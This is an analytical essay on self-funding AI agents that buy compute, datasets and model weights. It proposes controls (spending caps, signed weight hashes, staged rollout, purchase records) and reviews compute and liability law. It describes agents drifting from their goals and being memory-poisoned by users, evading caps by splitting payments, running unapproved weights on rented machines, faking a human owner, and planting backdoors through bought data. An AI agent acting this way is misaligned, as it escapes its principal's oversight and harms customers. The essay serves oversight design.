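Two Spore.fun agents, Adam and Eve, started with identical code. When a developer proposed adding suggestions from the community to their offspring, Adam rejected the idea and Eve welcomed it. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to the agents' separate experiences on X. But language models often give different answers to the same question, so two posts are weak evidence of different goals. There is stronger evidence that outsiders could change an agent's behaviour without touching its code. Users repeated an insult to one agent so often that it entered the agent's memory and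 the agent began to repeat it.

Automaton's protected rules and change log offer some defence against drift. COAI Research objects that the agent's own software enforces the protection, and that tests of one version may not apply to the next. One way to measure drift would be to test an agent's first and latest versions in the same situations, including some where cheating would benefit the agent. None of the accounts of Automaton or Spore.fun reports such a comparison, so drift remains a plausible risk of unknown size.

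### When nobody answers for the agent

Courts currently look for a person or company behind an AI system. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 ruling in which a federal judge in Florida allowed a lawsuit to proceed against a chatbot's developers after a teenager's suicide. Blame would be much harder to assign for an agent that had copied and rewritten itself many times since its developer last controlled it.

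Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, imagine what happens when the owner of a self-funding agent dies or loses the keys to it. The agent keeps trading, and if it runs out of money, anyone can restart it by adding funds to its wallet. They compare such agents to feral cats, which, unlike pets, have no owner who is liable for them, and which kill over a billion birds a year in the United States through normal hunting.

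Their deliberately speculative work includes a fictional technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent to have a human owner and an heir. In their scenario, the standard fails when an agent obtains a fake human identity and names it as its owner.

The agents on record have human owners. Spore.fun's developers had a switch that could stop any agent, and X requires a phone number for accounts that use its developer tools. But an owner who never checks an agent may be little better than no owner. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objected to Wen's project because it increases the "feedback distance" between people and AI, according to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*.

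Not having an owner also makes it harder for an agent to earn money honestly. Platforms close accounts that they can't connect to a responsible person, and many customers want someone to complain to. An ownerless agent would be left with buyers and services that make few checks. Qu and colleagues warn that a profit-seeking agent may drift into spam or fraud if these pay better, and an agent shut out of ordinary markets would have more reason to do so. They expect good safety training to reduce this risk but not remove it.

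### Can models get resources and keep themselves running?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on skills they would need to spread across the internet, such as obtaining computing power on their own. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers results up to the third quarter of 2025, found that several of these skills were improving, but only in controlled, simplified environments. Models' success rate on general software tasks that take a person about an hour had risen from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40%.

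These figures are more than a year old, and today's much more capable models would probably score considerably higher. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that an agent can earn enough to keep running, because an agent that can obtain a server once may still be unable to pay for it every month. In a real environment, it would also face companies that close its accounts and competitors that copy whatever works.

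### The sceptics' case

Sceptics can point out that every agent described here either lost money, published no financial accounts or made its money from speculation, and that people paid for the servers. Qu and colleagues themselves cite a 2025 test in which the best agents completed only 2.5% of realistic freelance projects to a professional standard, but that result is too old to be a guide to current models. The difficulties with customers and closed accounts are better evidence for scepticism, because a more capable model doesn't automatically solve them.

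Qu and colleagues reply that an agent could survive on one narrow service, or on occasional profitable periods, without being good at everything. Falling model prices also make more services worthwhile. The public record is biased toward failures, because a failed agent can still sell its story, while a profitable one has good reason to stay quiet. The sceptics are right about the cases on record, but these cases can't show that self-funding agents will remain unprofitable.

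A single well-documented agent could establish that an agent can support itself. Its accounts would have to show that customers with no link to its maker covered all its costs for at least six months, counting servers and models at market prices. An auditor would need to trace those customers, since the maker could fake the income by paying the agent from other wallets. To show that it can also pay for its own improvement, the agent would have to buy an upgrade from its earnings and then out-earn otherwise identical agents that lack it, by more than its price.

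## Limits on what agents may buy and how they may use it

A principal who funds an agent can also restrict what it does with the money. The invoice agent needs some freedom to buy, or a person would have to approve every two-cent reading of a smudged page, but it doesn't need to be free to deploy any model weights it finds. Wallet software can already limit payments. Limits on changes to the model are less developed, and they matter more because an agent can download many models without paying.

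### Separating earning, buying and changing the model

The invoice agent takes in $5,000 a month and pays out $4,400 in refunds and running costs. It can do all of this without permission to buy a dataset, and it can own a dataset without permission to train on it. The principal can keep these powers apart:

1. Customers pay into an account that the agent can see but can't spend from.
2. Each month, the principal's software moves $4,400 into a second account for refunds and running costs.
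3. A third account holds money for improvements, up to a monthly cap.
4. The agent can't replace its own weights. Its server loads a model only if the model's hash is on a list that the principal has signed.

Besides the wallet limits mentioned earlier, Gong recommends requiring a person's approval for purchases above a set price and having a way to cancel the agent's authority in an emergency. Unlike Automaton's written rules, these controls don't depend on the agent's own software. But a wallet can't assess whether a purchase makes sense for the principal, so other software or a person has to decide that.

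### A cap of half the surplus

Suppose the principal lets the agent spend half of its $600 monthly surplus on improvements. At $300 a month, the agent needs five months to save for the $1,450 checkpoint, compared with three if it could save the full surplus. That gives a reviewer plenty of time to check the seller, the licence and the checkpoint's ancestry, provided the agent has to name the purchase when it starts saving.

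The delay can also make a good purchase unprofitable. If the checkpoint will be out of date in six months, no matter when the agent buys it, an agent that saves for five months gets only one month of use, worth $600. An agent that saves for three months gets $1,800 of use, and the checkpoint still pays for itself. Caps can therefore burden harmless agents. The remedy is to cap only what the agent may spend without approval. A principal who is satisfied after two weeks can then advance the money, and the checkpoint brings in about $3,300.

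A cap set as a percentage of the agent's surplus rises as the surplus grows. The first checkpoint doubles the monthly surplus to $1,200, so a 50% cap rises from $300 to $600, and the agent can afford another $1,450 checkpoint after three months. With the cap fixed at $300, it would again need five months. The principal should set the cap in dollars and raise it only after checking how the last purchase turned out.

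The cap should also cover the month's total spending, because an agent can split a large purchase into many small payments. It should cover all of a principal's agents together, because otherwise five copies of the invoice agent with $300 each could buy the checkpoint in the first month.

Of all these limits, spending caps have been used most in practice. The agent described earlier, which earned $50 in 79 days, spent exactly its budget of $30 a day. The cap limited its owner's loss but didn't improve how the agent spent the money. Gong's fuller set of controls is still a proposal, with no reported trial.

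### Stricter rules for training inputs

A wrong answer from a rented model spoils one invoice and costs the agent $0.50. A bad dataset can affect 100,000 invoices a month for as long as the agent uses the resulting weights. Rules for the two should differ accordingly:

| Purchase | What the invoice agent may do alone | What must happen first |
|---|---|---|
| An answer or search for the current task | Buy from approved sellers within its running budget | Nothing |
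| Compute to run the approved model | Rent at up to 10% above a public index | Nothing |
| A dataset | Have a broker test it, and start saving | A check of its origin, its licence and who or what labelled it |
| Compute for training | Ask for it | Approval of the training data |
| A checkpoint or adapter, even a free one | Ask for a trial | A check of its licence and ancestry, then the tests described below |

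Payment records alone don't show which rule applies. The agent could buy 5,000 readings from a stronger model at two cents each, for $100 in total, and then fine-tune on them. These would look like payments for ordinary services, but the agent would end up with a dataset labelled by somebody else's model, along with any traits the labels carry. The principal should apply the stricter rule when data enters a training run. One way to enforce this is to let training jobs read only from a folder that the agent can't write to.

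A spending cap can't stop an agent from using free weights, such as the adapter in the earlier example that made the invoice agent 0.9 points more accurate. The list of approved hashes can block them because it doesn't depend on price, but it works only on servers that the principal controls. An agent that can rent a machine elsewhere can run any weights there, which is a good reason to restrict how it gets compute.

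### Review before new weights go into use

The reviewer first runs the new weights on a separate machine with no access to customers or money, and tests them for accuracy, performance on unrelated tasks and, as far as possible, planted behaviour. The old and new models then process the same live invoices for a while, but customers get only the old model's answers.

This comparison takes little human work. The agent handles about 3,300 invoices a day, so it needs just over a day to collect the 3,600 needed to reliably distinguish a 2.8% error rate from a 4% one. At those rates, the two models disagree on at most 6.8% of the invoices, or about 245, and a person has to check only those. Where the models agree, they are either both right or both wrong in the same way, so those invoices don't affect the comparison. Running the second model costs up to an extra $80 a day.

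If the new model does better, it can take over 1% of the invoices, then 10%, then all of them. If it misread every invoice it handled, one day of refunds would cost about $17 at the 1% stage, compared with about $1,670 at full volume. The principal keeps the old weights ready throughout so it can switch back within minutes.

A week of review delays accuracy gains worth about $140, which is small compared with the $3,600 at stake. The review may still miss a backdoor whose trigger never occurs during that week, so the ordinary software that compares account numbers has to stay in place. Software companies have long released new versions in stages like this. Since no agent has yet been shown to buy weights for itself, nobody has tried the full procedure on such a purchase.

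### Purchase records and a stopping rule

For each version of the model, the principal should record the hash, the parent models, the training data, the sellers, the prices and licences, the test results, who approved it and when it was in use. If someone later discovers that dataset B contains poisoned invoices, the principal can use the record to find which versions were trained on B and go back to the last one that wasn't.

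Gong would also record the version of the spending rules in force at the time and the outcome of any referral to a person. Gong warns against treating an agent's explanation for a purchase as proof that it had permission. An agent may give good reasons for a purchase it had no authority to make, or stay within its authority while someone manipulates it. The record therefore has to show how the agent reached its decision and who allowed it to act.

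The principal can also set a reinvestment ratio above which all purchases of improvements stop until a person has found out why the ratio is so high. If the limit is 3, the first checkpoint, at 2.48, and the second, at 1.24, would both pass. A much higher ratio might mean that the agent has found a way to make each improvement cheaper than the last, or that it is earning money dishonestly. If the first checkpoint also made errors harder to notice, and customers missed half of the remaining 2,800 errors a month, the agent would save another $700 in refunds. The ratio would rise to about 5.4 and trigger the stop.

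The principal should calculate the ratio from its own accounts, not from the agent's forecasts. Even then, the rule can stop a harmless agent. The free adapter is worth $2,700, so if testing it costs $100, its ratio is 27 and the agent would be stopped. A brief check of the accounts should be enough to let it continue. Missing a dangerous agent is a more serious error, and the rule can do this because the ratio won't rise if the agent gains a dangerous ability that it doesn't sell. The rule is untested, and it can supplement a review of new weights but can't replace one.

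### Keeping research agents away from compute

Tomašev and colleagues recommend a stricter limit for agents that do AI research. They say these agents should work in sandboxes, which are strictly isolated computing environments, with no access to the web and no ability to acquire computing power on their own. This recommendation responds to two risks discussed earlier, that an agent may gather resources whatever its task and that its goals may drift as it changes itself. They would also build safety checks into every round of improvement.

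This is an exception in a paper that otherwise advocates letting AI scientists buy data and laboratory time from one another at machine speed. Its plan for public computing centres offers a milder model, in which software would grant routine requests automatically and bring in a person depending on the size of the request and the system's confidence in its assessment of the proposal.

The milder rule seems sufficient for the invoice agent. It does modest AI research by choosing training data and retraining its own model, but 150 hours on one chip are unlikely to set off a fast self-improvement loop. The principal's software could book those hours once the data has passed its checks. An agent that invents better training methods is different because each discovery could make the next one easier. Cutting it off from the web and extra compute would slow its work, but Tomašev and colleagues report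 no trial that measures by how much.

### How far to seal off a market of agents

Limits on a single agent don't prevent problems that arise when thousands of agents act at once. *Virtual Agent Economies* therefore considers the market as a whole. It classifies sandbox economies by origin and permeability. People may build such an economy on purpose, perhaps for safe experiments, or it may grow as more companies use agents. Its permeability is how much it and the human economy affect each other. If it is fully permeable and nobody planned it, the agents are taking part in the ordinary economy.

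The main worry is contagion, in which a shock caused by agents spreads to the human economy. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading programs are thought to have made American share prices collapse faster than people could react. Agents that buy compute could cause a similar shock in a smaller market. Suppose 10,000 agents like the invoice agent all decide to train in the same month. With a cap of $300 each, they can spend $3 million, which rents about 2,000 chips for the month at $2 an hour. If each could borrow $3,000, they could rent about 20,000 chips, and prices would rise much more for human businesses that use the same chips. A spending cap therefore also makes the market less permeable, because it limits how much agents' buying can affect those businesses.

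A separate currency for agents could further insulate the outside economy from the market. Principals would buy credits with dollars, agents would trade in those credits, and people would oversee conversion between the two. If prices inside the market collapsed, limits on conversion could slow the flow of money in or out. They wouldn't stop faulty goods from causing harm outside the market. A poisoned checkpoint bought with credits and used to process invoices could still send real money to the wrong account.

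No sandbox economy can be completely sealed and still be useful, because its goods have to reach people at some point. Sealed markets exist only as experiments, such as the simulated Diagon market. In the x402 payments of 2026, agents pay ordinary companies in digital dollars, which is close to the permeable, unplanned economy that *Virtual Agent Economies* predicts will emerge by default.

Permeability is also hard to control because it depends on everyone's choices. If one market limits the exchange of credits and another doesn't, agents in a hurry can use the other, and the strict market loses their fees. Even without a rival, an operator has a reason to be lax. At the 1.5% fee used earlier, it earns $21.75 when the $1,450 checkpoint sells and nothing when it blocks the sale. The expected harm from an untested checkpoint was $500 in the earlier example, and most of it may fall on other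 people. The operator would lose money by allowing such sales only if it had to bear more than about 4.4% of that harm.

Independent testers could help, but a tester that depends on sellers for business has the same problem. Tomašev and colleagues propose choosing auditors of scientific results at random and not telling them whose work they are checking. A checkpoint marketplace could do the same with its testers.

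### Identity rules for customers of compute providers

An agent can get data and model weights from almost anywhere, but it needs chips to use them. Because files are easy to copy, Tomašev and colleagues consider compute the most robust place to control access to powerful AI research systems. They would give trusted institutions access through monitored cloud services, verify users' identities and trace misuse to the people responsible.

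American rules on who may rent compute concern national security and foreign customers, not AI agents. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report when one trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. According to Lawfare, a report would include the planned computing power, the start and end dates and the customer's security practices, and the government could make the provider close an account. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the proposal as not enacted in March 2025, and it seems never to have taken effect.

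The bureau, which runs US export controls, took a different approach in November 2026. Until then, its controls restricted shipping advanced chips but not renting them over the internet. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces that position to an official opinion from 2009. Since November 19, a company has needed a licence to export such chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to a company headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same rule applies if the ultimate parent of the company receiving the compute is in one of those places.

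Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. An Nvidia H100 is rated at about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that already provide this much to such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

An agent that rents one chip is far below this threshold. But a data centre has to know where its customers' parent companies are based to tell whether it has reached the limit, so fewer providers may be willing to serve an agent with an anonymous wallet. The same rule removed the separate export category for AI model weights, which the bureau had said in May 2025 it wouldn't enforce. American controls have therefore become stricter for compute and looser for checkpoints.

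Other identity checks apply case by case or are still proposals. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) reports that the government makes customer checks a condition of some chip export licences. FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), proposed in June, would require stablecoin issuers to identify their customers. A bill introduced in Congress that month would allow but not require cloud providers to report suspected misuse, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

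The history of these rules supports the objection that buyers move to where the limits are loosest. Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out in May that Chinese companies could legally rent compute from clouds in third countries or in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the November rule as a response to the use of data centres in third countries. Regulators can slowly follow buyers from one data centre to the next, but they have much less chance of following a file that anyone can copy.

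### When changing a model makes someone its provider

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to meet duties such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. Someone who modifies another company's model can also become a provider. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this generally happens if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out how much compute that was, the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model is a third of 10²³ operations. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

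The invoice agent's principal is far below that limit. On a chip that continuously performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, 150 hours of fine-tuning take 5.4 × 10²⁰ operations, about a sixtieth of the limit. The test measures compute rather than changes in behaviour, so a short run that planted a backdoor would also fall below the limit.

Under the Act's separate test for high-risk systems, a company takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on such a system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Judging whether a person is creditworthy is a high-risk use, unlike reading invoices. If the invoice agent bought a checkpoint that predicts which people will pay their bills, and its principal started using it to decide who gets credit, the principal would become the provider of a high-risk system. Most of these duties were originally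 set to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring.

### Who pays for a bad purchase and the harm it causes

An AI agent can't owe money, so its purchases bind somebody else. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, lets software agents form a contract even if no person has reviewed the terms. The invoice agent's principal would therefore normally have to pay for the checkpoint even if it had never heard of the seller. If the agent had exceeded its cap, the principal could argue that it never authorised the purchase, but the seller could reply that it couldn't have known about the cap. The principal should therefore publish the cap in a form that sellers' software can check.

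Existing law also covers much of the harm to other people. Tomašev and colleagues expect most liability for AI research to follow current practice, in which institutions are liable for their workers' negligence and manufacturers for defective products. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, a California law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously, though the injured person still has to prove the rest of the case.

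The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. It counts software as a product, and a company that substantially modifies a product and puts it into use can be liable as its manufacturer. The injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not negligence. The directive covers harm to people, their property and their private data, but not a company's financial losses. If a purchased checkpoint changed an account number and a business customer's $10,000 went to a thief, the customer would have to rely on its contract with the agent's principal or on national law.

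The principal could then try to recover the money from whoever sold the checkpoint. It would have to show that the fault was already in the weights it bought and didn't come from its own fine-tuning or from another model it had merged in. It probably couldn't show this without a saved copy of each version.
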